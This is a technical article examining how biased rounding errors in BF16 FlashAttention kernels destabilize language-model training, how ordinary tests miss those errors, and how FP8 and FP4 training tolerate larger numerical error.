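The subtraction is necessary because the weights in a row always add up to 1, so raising one score lowers the other weights. The gradient for a score therefore depends on how far its dP is from the row's weighted average, Σⱼ PⱼdPⱼ. Since dPⱼ is the dot product of dO and Vⱼ, this average equals the dot product of dO and Σⱼ PⱼVⱼ, which is O. FlashAttention computes the average from O because a row of O has only 64 numbers in GPT-2, while computing it directly would require the whole row of P and dP. The two methods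 give the same result in exact arithmetic, but if the forward kernel has rounded O to BF16, δ will contain the rounding error.

### Narrowing down the source

Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure in a GPT-2 with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They recorded the data order from a failed run and reused it in every later run, so that only the arithmetic differed. To identify failing configurations sooner, they also tracked the spectral norm of the weight matrices, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector.

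| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| One block for the whole text (no tiling) | loss exploded |
| FlashAttention in layer 2 only | loss exploded |
| Standard attention in layer 2 only | stable |
| δ computed from P and dP instead of O | stable |
| O recomputed in FP32 during the backward pass | stable |
| O computed in FP32 during the forward pass | stable |
| O computed in FP32 for six heads of layer 2 | stable |

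Training also failed without tiling, which had been a plausible cause because it regroups the sums, so Qiu and Yao used the simpler untiled version from then on. They looked at layer 2 because the spectral norm of its attention weights jumped abnormally.

The experiments with δ then tested the shortcut separately from the rest of the kernel. Computing δ from P and dP restored stability, as did keeping the shortcut but using an FP32 version of O in it. In the run with an FP32 forward output, all other operations stayed in BF16. The six heads had the query weights with the largest spectral norms, and Qiu and Yao studied the worst of them, head 8, in detail.

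Luck is unlikely to explain the stable runs, because every change that gave layer 2 a more accurate δ prevented the explosion, and both changes that left its δ inaccurate did not. A single stable run could have been luck, since any change in rounding alters training slightly. Qiu and Yao cite an earlier study in which only about 10% of GPT-2 runs diverged in pure BF16.

### How the error reaches the weights

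For each token T, let e_T be the δ computed from the BF16 output minus the δ computed from the FP32 output. Nothing else in the formula for dS differs, so the accurate row of dS minus the computed row is e_T times that token's row of P. Multiplying by the keys gives the error in the query gradient:

accurate dQ_T − computed dQ_T = α e_T k̄_T

where k̄_T is the average of the keys, weighted by token T's attention.

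The layer produces each query by multiplying the token's input vector x_T by a weight matrix W_Q, so the error in the weight gradient follows from the usual rule gxᵀ, added up over tokens:

accurate dW_Q − computed dW_Q = α Σ_T e_T k̄_T x_Tᵀ

Each k̄_T x_Tᵀ is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, here x_Tᵀ. If these matrices had little in common, their sum would stay fairly small. Qiu and Yao found instead that they looked alike across tokens and training steps. The matrices for token 50 at step 6,610 and token 718 at step 6,619, for example, had similar columns at the same two input features. Replacing them all with one common matrix R gives

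accurate dW_Q − computed dW_Q ≈ α (Σ_T e_T) R

The size and direction of the error at each step depend on a single number, Σ_T e_T. Qiu and Yao added it up over steps 6,580 to 6,680, shortly before the explosion, and found that it was consistently positive. If its sign had varied at random, the errors of successive steps would mostly have cancelled.

When the sum is positive, the computed gradient contains too little of R. The optimizer moves the weights against the gradient, so it pushes W_Q slightly too far in the direction of R. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step adds an error of about ηα(Σ_T e_T)R to the weights, and n steps with similar sums add about n times as much. These runs used AdamW, which rescales each weight's update, so the error grows less regularly but still accumulates if it keeps the same direction.

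Qiu and Yao clipped large gradients, but this did not help because clipping scales down the whole gradient, so the error remains the same fraction of it. They trained without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step and might have slowed the growth.

As W_Q grows in one direction, its spectral norm rises. Larger query weights tend to produce larger scores, which make softmax concentrate more attention on a few tokens. This concentration also produces the biased rounding errors, so Qiu and Yao describe the process as a vicious cycle.

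### Where the sign comes from

The error in δ is the product of dO and the error in O, added up over the features of the head:

e_T = Σᵢ dO[T, i] × (O_low[T, i] − O_high[T, i])

where O_low is the BF16 output and O_high the FP32 one. At token 718, features 20 and 29 had large errors. In both, dO and the output error were negative, so their product was positive. Qiu and Yao saw the same match in signs at other tokens.

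The way the kernel computes softmax helps explain the negative output errors. The kernel subtracts the row's highest score m, as is usual, so the unnormalized weights are P̄ = exp(S − m). It then computes P̄V and divides by the row sum of P̄. Every token that has the highest score, including any that tie, gets a weight of exactly e⁰ = 1. The output error jumped at those tokens. Computing only the product P̄V in FP32 was enough to stabilize training.

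Computers normally round a number exactly halfway between two neighbours to the even one. In decimal, 2.5 becomes 2 and 3.5 becomes 4. One error is negative and the other positive, and over many such cases they cancel. But if 0.01 is added to both numbers first, 2.51 becomes 3 and 3.51 becomes 4, so both errors are positive. *Low-Precision Attention May Have Biased Rounding Errors* (苏, 2025) describes this as a sum of two large numbers and one small one, all with the same sign.

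The sum of two BF16 numbers with the same sign and exponent can need nine significant bits instead of eight. If the ninth bit is 1, the sum lies exactly halfway between two BF16 values. In one case from the failing run, the two large terms were −2.40625 and −2.296875. Their sum, −4.703125, is halfway between −4.6875 and −4.71875, and rounding to even would give −4.6875. But tokens with tiny attention weights had already added about −0.00087, so the total was −4.70399, which rounds to −4.71875, an error of −0.0148.

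If the ninth bit is 0, rounding drops the small terms, and the error is tiny and positive. So about half of such sums have a negative error of nearly half the gap between BF16 values, and the other half have almost no error. The average error is about a quarter of the gap and has the same sign as the values, which were mostly negative in feature 20.

Weights of exactly 1 matter because multiplying by 1 leaves a value's eight significant bits unchanged. Multiplying by a weight such as 0.7 gives a product with many more bits. Sums of such products fall anywhere between two adjacent BF16 values, so they round up about as often as down.

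An FP32 accumulator does not prevent the collapse. In Qiu and Yao's analysis, the low-precision version sums the products in FP32 and rounds to BF16 only once, at the end. They describe errors accumulating over many additions within the product, but with only one rounding, the accumulation that matters must be across tokens and training steps.

The order of rounding and division is less clear. The example rounds the sum before dividing by the row sum of P̄, while Qiu and Yao's printed algorithm divides before storing the output. If a kernel also rounds only after dividing, the small terms affect both the sum and the divisor. They can then move the result to either side of the halfway point, so the bias may be weaker than the example suggests.

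### Changing what softmax subtracts

Softmax gives the same result whatever constant the kernel subtracts from a row of scores, because every exponential changes by the same factor. Qiu and Yao used this to avoid weights of exactly 1. If the highest score in a row is positive and occurs more than once, their kernel subtracts β times that score, with β between 2 and 8. If the repeated highest score is negative, it subtracts nothing. It handles all other rows as before.

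For example, if the highest score is 3 and is repeated, and β = 2, the kernel subtracts 6, so the largest weights are e⁻³, or about 0.05. The backward pass needs no change.

A simpler fix would be to subtract a little more than the highest score in every row, but Qiu and Yao warn that this creates a new bias. If the kernel subtracted 1 more than the highest score, every top weight would be e⁻¹, or 0.36788, which BF16 always rounds down to 0.36719. Multiplying by values with the same sign would then give errors with the same sign. When the subtracted amount depends on the row's own scores, the rounding varies from row to row.

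With β = 2, Qiu and Yao trained the small GPT-2 for 600,000 steps without an explosion, once with AdamW and once with a newer optimizer, Muon. The change also stabilized a larger GPT-2. However, in later work on FlashAttention-3, *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the released code stalled because its shifted exponentials underflowed to zero. They also found that rounding dS to BF16 causes a second error, which no change to the forward pass can remove.

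苏 offers a different explanation for the fix: subtracting more makes all the exponentials smaller, so the smallest terms underflow to zero and no longer affect how a halfway case rounds. This can explain only part of the result, because shrinking every term by the same factor leaves their relative sizes unchanged until they approach the bottom of the format's range. With β = 2, the terms large enough to affect an FP32 sum would become that small only if the highest score were about 70 or more. When the highest score is lower, the fix must work by removing the weights of exactly 1, as Qiu and Yao say.

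Su would prefer stochastic rounding, which has no fixed halfway point at which a tiny term can change the result, but most matrix units on current chips do not support it.

### Cause or symptom

苏 saw similar trouble in layers 2 to 4 while training Kimi K2, a large language model from Moonshot, but doubts that rounding fully explains it. The bias arises only when attention is concentrated on a few tokens. In a small model that was training normally, 苏 found that the top token received less than 0.2 of the weight on average, and the top 400 of 4,096 tokens together received only 0.9. A model with several weights of exactly 1 in a row may therefore already be failing, and the rounding error could be a result of the collapse as well as a cause. 苏 also points out that rounding doesn't explain why only certain layers fail, or why attention scores grow out of control more often with Muon than with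 Adam.

Qiu and Yao's experiments partly address this objection. Changing only the precision of O determined whether the loss exploded, so the rounding error was a necessary cause in this setup. But the experiments don't show what concentrated the attention. Rows with repeated highest scores became more common before the loss exploded at around step 7,000, which is consistent with either order of events.

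The pattern is also not enough to make a model fail. Qiu and Yao found repeated highest scores and similar rank-one matrices in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but they say this doesn't mean the model would fail in BF16 training. They reproduced their findings on two kinds of NVIDIA chip and one from Huawei, but they analyzed only one failure in detail, in GPT-2.

### An error well inside the tolerance

Qiu and Yao do not compare these errors with the tolerance of any test. PyTorch's default BF16 tolerance of 1.6% is about four times the largest error that a single rounding can cause. In the example above, the error of 0.0148 is 0.31% of the correct value, and the default rule would allow an error of 0.075, about five times as large.

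A stricter tolerance would not help, since −4.71875 is the BF16 value closest to the exact total and even a perfect kernel with BF16 output would return it. The weakness is in the choice of precision, because the backward pass computes δ from an output with only eight significant bits.

Comparing gradients directly could reveal the error, but ordinary random inputs would mostly hide it. Two keys would rarely tie for the highest score, and the values in each feature would have mixed signs, so the errors would too. If the keys are centred on zero, their weighted average k̄_T tends to be small, which shrinks the error in the query gradient.

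*FLAMIA* (2026) describes a low-precision attention kernel for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips whose backward pass deliberately uses the same tiling and the same way of computing exponentials as the forward pass. In experiments, the developers found that a mismatch in either could destabilize training even when the gradients from a single step remained very similar. They conclude that a single-step comparison cannot establish that training will be stable.

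Qiu and Yao's running total of Σ_T e_T revealed the bias because it kept the sign of each error and came from the failing run. A developer could compute the same total for another attention kernel, but would need inputs saved from a training run in which attention had already become concentrated.

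## FlashAttention-3 gradients that go wrong after 25 billion tokens

Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 450 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, using FlashAttention-3 in BF16 on NVIDIA's Hopper chips. Training looked healthy for the first 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient, rose from about 0.4 to more than 400, and the loss climbed and never fully recovered.

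The final loss was 1.866, compared with 1.665 for the same model trained with FP32 attention. A gap of 0.2 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) means the model gave the correct next token a probability about 18% lower on average. No value overflowed or became NaN. Without the FP32 run for comparison, a developer could easily have blamed the data or the learning rate.

### One forward pass, two backward passes

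A large gradient can be correct if the loss is steep at the current weights. To check whether this was the case, Chen and colleagues took saved copies of the model and ran eight documents through each. They changed only how layers 5 and 11 computed the backward pass of attention, because attention scores in those two layers had grown by orders of magnitude. They kept the loss and the attention outputs of all 24 layers bit-for-bit identical.

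| Backward pass in layers 5 and 11 | Gradient norm at 27.3B tokens | At 33.6B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-3 | 36.7 | 5,354 |
| Same, with an accurate forward output for the first token | 36.4 | 5,354 |
| Same, with an accurate forward output for all tokens | 2.5 | 19.7 |
| FP32 | 2.3 | 18.2 |

Almost all of the gradient at 33.6 billion tokens was therefore numerical error from two backward passes. The test also detected the fault early. At 27.3 billion tokens, the gradient on these documents was already 16 times too large, although the norm in the training log had not yet passed 10.

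The typical score in layer 11 was about 51,000, compared with 7 in the FP32 run, and 99.4% of queries had more than 0.999 of their attention on a single token. A small change in such a query hardly affects the output, so its true gradient is close to zero, and even a small absolute error can be much larger than the gradient itself. For one book, the layer's forward output was off by only 0.19%, but its query gradient was about 100 times too large.

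### A largest weight that is not exactly 1

Using an accurate forward output removed most of the excess, so the fault involved the shortcut that Qiu and Yao had identified in GPT-2, in which the backward pass computes δ from the stored BF16 output. In this run, the way the forward pass computed softmax made the stored output less accurate than BF16 rounding alone would have.

GPUs compute powers of 2 faster than powers of e, so the kernel multiplies each score x by a constant a and computes 2^(xa − ma), where m is the highest score in the row. It first computes ma and rounds it, then computes xa − ma with a fused multiply-add, an instruction that rounds only the final result. For the highest score, xa − ma should be exactly 0, but it instead equals the rounding error in ma.

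That difference is negligible for ordinary scores. But for a score of 50,000, the product is about 72,000, where FP32 values are 0.0078 apart. The difference can then reach 0.0039, which makes the weight 1.0027 instead of 1. The kernel rounds the weight to 1 in BF16 before multiplying it by the values, but adds the unrounded 1.0027 to the row sum it divides by. This makes the output 0.27% too small before it is rounded.

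PyTorch's developers already knew about this hazard. *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, a post on their forum, gives a short function that should return 1 but returns infinity once PyTorch compiles it. Someone replied that the instruction is fine and the mistake is expecting its result to cancel a product that the program rounded separately. FlashAttention-2 gained an option to avoid the fused instruction. According to a comment in Hugging Face's *softmax.h*, which adapts FlashAttention's code, PyTorch turns this option on and FlashAttention does not.

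According to Chen and colleagues, the fix never reached FlashAttention-3, because the original report involved extreme scores and looked like a corner case. They repaired the kernel by subtracting the highest score before scaling. With this change in every layer, the gradient norm at 33.6 billion tokens fell from 5,354 to 18.9.

### A row that no longer adds up to zero

On inputs saved from the affected layers, the repaired kernel still computed the query gradient with a median error of 219% of the gradient's size.

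The reason lies in a property of exact attention. If the same vector b is added to every key, all the scores in a row change by the same amount, which softmax ignores. The query gradient can therefore depend only on how the keys differ from one another. Let gⱼ = Pⱼ(dPⱼ − δ) be the entries of one row of the score gradient dS. Since the weights Pⱼ add up to 1 and δ is the weighted average of dPⱼ,

Σⱼ gⱼ = Σⱼ PⱼdPⱼ − δ Σⱼ Pⱼ = δ − δ = 0

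The query gradient is dq = α Σⱼ gⱼkⱼ, so adding b to every key changes it by αb Σⱼ gⱼ, which is zero.

FlashAttention-3 rounds each gⱼ to a BF16 value tⱼ before multiplying it by the key, and the rounded values generally add up to some small number ρ instead of zero. Splitting each key into the weighted average k̄ and its distance from that average gives

computed dq − exact dq = α Σⱼ (tⱼ − gⱼ)(kⱼ − k̄) + αρk̄

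The sum on the right is ordinary rounding error, which stays small when the keys are close together. The term αρk̄, which Chen and colleagues call the leak, grows with the keys' distance from zero, no matter how close together they are.

They give an example with four keys: (65536, 0), (65536, 1), (65536, 2) and (65536, 3). The query is zero, so each key gets a weight of 1/4, and α is 1/8. They choose the values so that the row of dS is

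g = (1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024, 0)

All four keys have the same first coordinate, so the first coordinate of the query gradient must be 0. But BF16 values just above 1 are 1/128 apart, so 1 + 3/1024 rounds to 1. The other entries are exact in BF16. The rounded row adds up to −3/1024, and the kernel returns

1/8 × 65,536 × (−3/1024) = −24

The second coordinate, about −0.126, is correct. An FP32 accumulator cannot prevent the error, because the numbers being multiplied are already wrong. A better forward pass cannot prevent it either, because the stored output in this example is exact.

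An error e in δ, as in the GPT-2 case, has the same effect, because it makes the row add up to −e. Rounding the output to BF16 for storage leaves a small e even if the output was computed perfectly. The 219% error therefore probably comes partly from that rounding and partly from rounding g, but the results on saved inputs don't separate the two. A repair that improves only δ would thus probably remove only part of the error. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, keeps the attention output in FP32 during training, which removes the rounding of the output but not of g.

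For a row with two keys, Chen and colleagues bound the leak, relative to the true gradient, by 2u‖k̄‖/‖k₁ − k₂‖, where u is the unit roundoff. Under this bound, the leak can be as large as the gradient once the keys are 128 times as far from zero as from each other. The ratio does not depend on how sharply attention concentrates. The bound is pessimistic for two keys, because the two entries of g are exact opposites and remain so after rounding. Rounding g alone can cause a leak only when a row has at least three keys.

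### Why ordinary tests pass

FlashAttention-3's tests check gradients, but the queries, keys and values in Hugging Face's *test_flash_attn.py* are standard normal random numbers. These keys average close to zero, which keeps k̄ small. The scores are also only a few units in size, which is too small for the fused multiply-add to matter.

Chen and colleagues measured the error of FlashAttention-3's gradients on 58 synthetic cases, including some in which all keys share a large offset. They also measured it on eight sets of inputs saved from layers 5 and 11 of the failing run, at 23.1 and 33.6 billion tokens.

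| Inputs | Query gradient, median error | Query gradient, largest error | Value gradient, median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic suite | 0.26% | 4,794% | 0.22% |
| Saved from the failing run | 773% | 41,000% or so in the worst layer* | 0.37% |

(*This figure is the median for layer 11 at 33.6 billion tokens, from a larger sample of 127 documents.)

A tester who looked only at the median error on the synthetic suite would see nothing wrong. Repairing the forward pass left the suite's largest error unchanged, so that error comes from the backward pass. Chen and colleagues designed the suite after they understood the fault, and someone writing an ordinary test would have had no reason to shift the keys.

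The error is even harder to detect in forward outputs. The 0.19% error in the book's output is about an eighth of PyTorch's relative tolerance for BF16. Earlier accuracy studies also used random inputs. The *FlashAttention-3* paper (2024) reports errors on normal random numbers with 0.1% outliers, which are also centred on zero. *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024) measured how far forward outputs deviated for random queries, keys and values. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) also tested on real inputs, because random inputs give nearly uniform attention and hide heads that focus on a few tokens.

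Larger random numbers expose some faulty arithmetic. In *SageBwd*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an attention kernel that uses 8-bit integers for most of its matrix products. When they raised the standard deviation of the queries and keys from 1 to 10, the error in the query gradient rose from 1.8% to 66%, while the error in the output rose only to 12%. Larger numbers alone do not expose the leak in BF16. In a simulation where Chen and colleagues rounded only the score gradient, a wider spread of scores changed the error by less than 10%, but a larger shared offset in the keys increased it steadily.

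Comparing FlashAttention-3 with another fast kernel could also miss the fault. On the saved inputs, FlashAttention-2 had practically the same error. NVIDIA's cuDNN library and PyTorch's fused kernels were wrong by about 220%, as was the repaired FlashAttention-3. PyTorch's unfused attention was wrong by only 0.4%.

FlashAttention-3 might pass its existing test even on the saved inputs. The test's tolerance includes an absolute allowance of at least 0.0016 in BF16. The incorrect query gradient for the book had a total norm of 0.0043 across many thousands of entries, so most entries must have been far below the allowance. A tester could avoid this problem by multiplying the incoming gradient by a large power of two, which scales the results without changing their relative errors.

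### Six runs that differ only in attention

Chen and colleagues trained the model from scratch with six versions of attention, using the same random seed and the same data order.

| Attention | Query-gradient error on saved inputs | Final loss | Final gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.38% | 1.665 | 0.10 |
| GProj | 0.34% | 1.665 | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention-3, repaired forward pass | 219% | 1.679 | 0.11 |
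| FlashAttention-3 | 773% | 1.866 | 31 |
| FlashAttention-3, key smoothing | not reported | 1.903 | 233 |
| Qiu and Yao's released code | 1,307% | stopped early | stopped early |

GProj (gauge projection) is their own fix. It keeps the repaired forward pass and restores the zero sum after rounding. If rⱼ are the attention weights in BF16 and m is their sum, it replaces each tⱼ with

tⱼ − (ρ/m)rⱼ

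These values add up to ρ − ρ = 0. In the four-key example, the correction adds 3/4096 to each entry, which brings the first coordinate from −24 to exactly 0 and changes the second by about 0.4%.

The key gradient needs an extra pass, because ρ is available only after the kernel has gone through every key in the row. A training step was 4.7% slower with GProj than with FlashAttention-3, and 33.4% slower with a fused FP32 kernel that Chen and colleagues wrote. They measured this on texts of 4,096 tokens, and the slowdown grows as attention takes up more of the step.

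The run with the repaired forward pass is the most instructive for testing because it trained stably to the end even though its query gradients were wrong by about twice their own size. The true query gradients in the affected layers are tiny, so the errors are still small next to the rest of the model's gradient. The final loss was 0.014 higher than with FP32 attention. This difference is small for a single run, but it is probably more than noise, because GProj and FP32 attention ended within 0.001 of each other despite their different arithmetic.

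The run also helps answer 苏's question about whether rounding error in GPT-2 causes attention to concentrate or only results from it. By 33.6 billion tokens, typical scores in layers 5 and 11 had reached 39,000 and 49,000 with the repaired kernel, but stayed at 8 and 7 with GProj, which has the same forward pass. The backward error therefore apparently drove up the scores in this model. Larger scores came with larger keys, which increased the error further.

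Key smoothing subtracts the unweighted average of all keys before the kernel runs. Zhang and colleagues found it essential for stable training with 8-bit attention, but here it only delayed the rise in the gradient norm by about 3 billion tokens. The leak depends on the average weighted by attention. When a query attends to a single token, that weighted average is the token's own key, which can still be large after smoothing.

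### The Qiu–Yao fix in a larger model

Qiu and Yao's change to softmax had stabilized two sizes of GPT-2, but in this model the loss got stuck near 2.3, and Chen and colleagues stopped the run at 13.2 billion tokens. The change doubles the amount subtracted from a row's scores when the highest ones are positive and nearly tied. Such near-ties become common as scores grow, because BF16 values above 128 are at least 1 apart.

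Suppose two keys tie with a score of 40. Subtracting 80 instead of 40 makes their weights e⁻⁴⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The released code keeps the sum of a block's weights at or above 10⁻¹⁰, so dividing by the sum no longer makes the weights add up to 1. By 12.6 billion tokens, this affected every block in about half of the rows in layers 15 to 23, and the attention output there bore no relation to the correct one.

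Qiu and Yao had warned that subtracting too much could cause underflow, and that their fix might not address other sources of error. The result also reflects the implementation as well as the idea. The released code keeps intermediate results and gradient totals in BF16, where FlashAttention-3 uses FP32, and this difference could account for some of the code's 1,307% error. A version with FP32 totals and a cap on the shift might do better, but it would still have the leak from rounding g.

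Other developers have applied Qiu and Yao's diagnosis in different ways. *TurboPairFormer* (2026) describes a kernel for protein-folding models that stores the output's rounding error as a second BF16 number and computes δ from the output and this error together. This lowered the errors in the query and key gradients without changing the output. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) computes δ from the attention weights instead of the output, but only for the first 128 tokens of a text. In Chen and colleagues' failing run, correcting the first token alone made almost no difference. They did not try correcting the first 128, but a repair limited to early tokens would be risky for a model that fails in this way.

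### How far the result extends

All six runs used the same model size, head dimension (64) and generation of NVIDIA chip, and each version ran only once. The model lacked query-key normalization, which many recent models use to limit the size of queries and keys. Its architecture was also unusual, because each layer's input was a learned mixture of the outputs of earlier layers.

Chen and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers with 102 million parameters and did not reproduce the failure. At a normal learning rate, replacing the attention backward pass with an FP32 version changed the model's gradient by at most 0.9%. At four times that rate, training became unstable, and in one run the gradient norm reached 4,914. The FP32 backward pass gave 4,989 on the same batch, so the large gradient was genuine. These models are weak evidence that ordinary transformers are safe, because they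 trained on only about 0.26 billion tokens, while the larger model showed no sign of failure for 25 billion.

Batch size may also matter. Zhang and colleagues' 8-bit attention matched full precision when each training step used 260,000 tokens, but ended with a loss 0.054 higher at 2.1 million tokens per step. They suggest that random variation between small batches masks a consistent error, though they don't rule out other effects of batch size. Chen and colleagues used 4.2 million tokens per step and did not vary it.

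Faulty backward passes have damaged other runs. *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026) reports that training a 390-million-parameter model with the FP8 attention in NVIDIA's Transformer Engine library failed on all three random seeds. Replacing only the backward pass with a BF16 version let the model train.

But a gradient can be inaccurate even when the attention kernel is correct. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (2026) found that on long prompts, BF16 gradients in the lower layers of Google's Gemma-4 carry almost no information about the FP32 gradients, because the gradient itself is extremely sensitive to small changes. Random changes of about 0.01% to the layers' outputs ruined most of the gradients tested, and BF16 alters those outputs by 0.3% to 1.3%. Chen and colleagues' comparison avoids this ambiguity because the kernel and the reference receive identical inputs.

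### Checking identities instead of averages

Exact attention has several properties that a tester can check without choosing a tolerance for typical error:

- Each row of the score gradient adds up to zero.
- Adding the same vector to every key leaves the query gradient unchanged.
- The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so its output equals its value and its query gradient is zero.

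Chen and colleagues built a test by shifting the keys. They set one coordinate of every query to zero and gave that coordinate the same value, 65,536, in every key. The scores and outputs stayed bit-for-bit the same, and the correct query gradient in that coordinate is zero. FlashAttention-3 returned errors of up to 665, and so did the version with the repaired forward pass. The test still needs some tolerance for rounding, but a rough one is enough to catch an error of that size.

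The same approach could work for other operations whose output should stay the same when the same number is added to every input. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes a similar problem in a language model's final layer, where softmax turns one number per possible next token into probabilities. The numbers 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, and so should 1,000 and 1,001. But BF16 values near 1,000 are 4 apart, so both numbers round to 1,000 and both probabilities become 0.5.

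When a kernel violates a mathematical identity, the tester knows it has a fault, but not how much the fault matters. FlashAttention-3 sometimes gives the first token a nonzero query gradient when it should be zero. This reveals the problem with the fused multiply-add, but correcting that token's gradient did not improve the model's overall gradient. To measure the fault's effect, the tester needs to compare the kernel with a more precise reference on realistic inputs.

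Those inputs should come from a run that used the kernel under test. On inputs from the GProj and FP32 runs, the layer 11 query gradients from FlashAttention-3 and cuDNN were both wrong by only 12% to 13%. Chen and colleagues treat this as the normal error of BF16, although it is about 50 times the median error on their synthetic suite. Two kernels that round in the same places would also be expected to have similar errors. The errors of several hundred percent appeared only on inputs from runs that inaccurate gradients had already pushed into extreme attention. A developer who saves inputs from a healthy run made with a more accurate kernel would therefore miss most of the problem, while the test with shifted keys can find it before training begins.

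## Numerical error that training absorbs in FP8 arithmetic and on faulty chips

The attention kernels ruined training with errors that look small in an ordinary test, but training often tolerates much larger errors in other parts of a network. Rounding an input to E4M3, the more precise FP8 format, can change it by about 6%, yet companies train large models with FP8 matrix products.

### A 14-bit accumulator

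DeepSeek trained its V3 language model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with most of the matrix products in FP8. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company kept higher precision for the more sensitive operations, including attention, normalization and the output layer.

The developers used NVIDIA's H800, a Hopper chip whose matrix units add FP8 products less precisely than they wanted. Before adding 32 products, the unit shifts them all to the scale of the largest and cuts off everything after about 14 bits. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) fed specially chosen numbers to the H100 and H200 and found the same behavior, with 13 bits kept after the binary point.

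With 13 fraction bits, a running total between 512 and 1,024 can change only in steps of 1/16. A product of 0.05 adds nothing, and a product of 0.1 counts as 0.0625. When all the products are positive, each of these errors makes the total too small.

DeepSeek measured a maximum relative error of nearly 2% when multiplying two random matrices, with each entry of the result a sum of 4,096 products. PyTorch's default relative tolerance for BF16 is 1.6%.

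DeepSeek's solution was to move the partial sum out of the matrix unit after every 128 products and add it to an FP32 total. If the products are positive and similar in size, the sum of 128 of them is about 1/32 as large as the sum of 4,096, so the rounding steps are about 32 times finer. The kernel also applies scaling factors at this point. Each group of 128 activations (the values passed between layers) has its own factor, as does each 128 × 128 block of weights, so an unusually large value reduces precision only within its own group or block.

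To test the design, DeepSeek trained two models in both FP8 and BF16. One had 16 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had 230 billion and trained on about 0.9 trillion. The FP8 loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 loss, which DeepSeek considers well within the randomness of training. Both FP8 runs used the FP32 totals and fine-grained scaling, so they don't show whether training would tolerate the 14-bit accumulator.

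A seemingly minor change to the scaling did make training fail. The backward pass needs the activation gradients grouped in a different direction, and DeepSeek tried to avoid regrouping them by using one scaling factor for each 128 × 128 block. The gradients still had eight bits, but a 16-billion-parameter model diverged when trained this way for around 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that some tokens have much larger gradients than others. The largest gradient in a block sets the scale, so the small ones lose most of their digits.

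### Newer chips and 4-bit training

DeepSeek asked chipmakers for more precise accumulators and repeated the request in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). NVIDIA's newer B200 has them. Khattak and Mikaitis found that its FP8 units keep 25 bits after the binary point instead of 13.

The precision can also depend on which instruction a kernel uses. On the H100, one matrix instruction uses the FP8 units, while another converts the inputs to FP16 and uses the more precise FP16 units. Two FP8 kernels for the same matrix product can therefore have very different accumulators on the same chip. According to *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026), NVIDIA's documentation describes Hopper's FP8 accumulation only as more precise than FP16 and less precise than FP32, and specifies nothing for the B200's matrix instructions.

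Since then, developers have started training in 4 bits. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format has two significant bits and a scaling factor for each small block of numbers. It has no value between 2 and 3 before scaling, so 2.5 must be rounded to one or the other, an error of 20%. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and its validation loss closely followed that of an FP8 run. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) extends this to 25 trillion tokens. Loss differed from that of BF16 training by less than 1% for a smaller model and less than 0.6% for a larger one, whose benchmark scores were comparable to those of its BF16 counterpart.

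In Chen and colleagues' runs, the repaired FlashAttention-3 ended with a loss 0.8% above that of FP32 attention. They treated this gap as a fault to fix, while NVIDIA accepts a gap of about the same size in exchange for arithmetic that takes much less compute. A developer therefore can't tell from a loss gap alone whether a kernel is acceptable.

Four-bit training also has limits. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) report that an 8-billion-parameter model with NVFP4 in every layer diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% of its layers in BF16, the same model trained to a trillion tokens and finished with a loss less than 1.2% above that of BF16 training. Earlier work on small models and short runs had suggested that no layers needed higher precision.

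Their best method rounds gradients so that the rounding errors average to zero, because biased errors can accumulate over a long training run, as they did with GPT-2. Correcting the bias in the gradients alone worked about as well as correcting it in every input to the backward matrix products.

### Matched training runs as a test

DeepSeek and NVIDIA both relied on matched training runs, in which two models train on the same data with the same settings and differ only in their arithmetic. The comparison tests the outcome developers care about, including whether later steps can correct earlier errors.

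Measuring the error of single operations takes much less compute than a training run but can be misleading. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares a version of NVFP4 with MXFP4, another 4-bit format, in the matrix products that pass gradients back through an 8-billion-parameter model. NVFP4 had the smaller error in all 288 comparisons. But after 160 billion tokens, the NVFP4 run's loss was 2.24% above BF16 and the MXFP4 run's was 2.11% above. That difference comes from a single batch and could be noise, but a hybrid version's loss ended 1.99% above the MXFP4 run's, a gap that is harder to dismiss as noise.

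The main drawback of a matched run is its cost. DeepSeek could afford to train a 230-billion-parameter model twice to test a number format it would use throughout its next model, but nobody can do that for each of the thousands of kernels a language model might write.

Random variation also limits what a matched run can detect. Agrusa and colleagues repeated one trillion-token run three times for each of their models, and the final losses differed by at most 0.03% to 0.06%. DeepSeek's limit of 0.25% is at least four times as large, so randomness seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. But that limit covered the entire run, and losses vary more at individual steps than at the end. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated runs of a small model, whose losses differed by at most 0.00046 at the end but by 0.0093 at the worst step. A developer who uses the worst step to define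 normal variation will accept an error 20 times as large as one who uses the final loss.

Failures can also appear after a test has ended. Problems appeared in DeepSeek's block-scaled model and Agrusa and colleagues' 4-bit model only after around 300 billion tokens, and FlashAttention-3's gradients went wrong after 25 billion. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of their methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. They conclude that short runs can detect catastrophic instability but can't show whether a method will preserve accuracy at scale. *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) warns that new FP8 methods may work only for the familiar architectures and settings that developers use to test them.

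### Training on faulty chips

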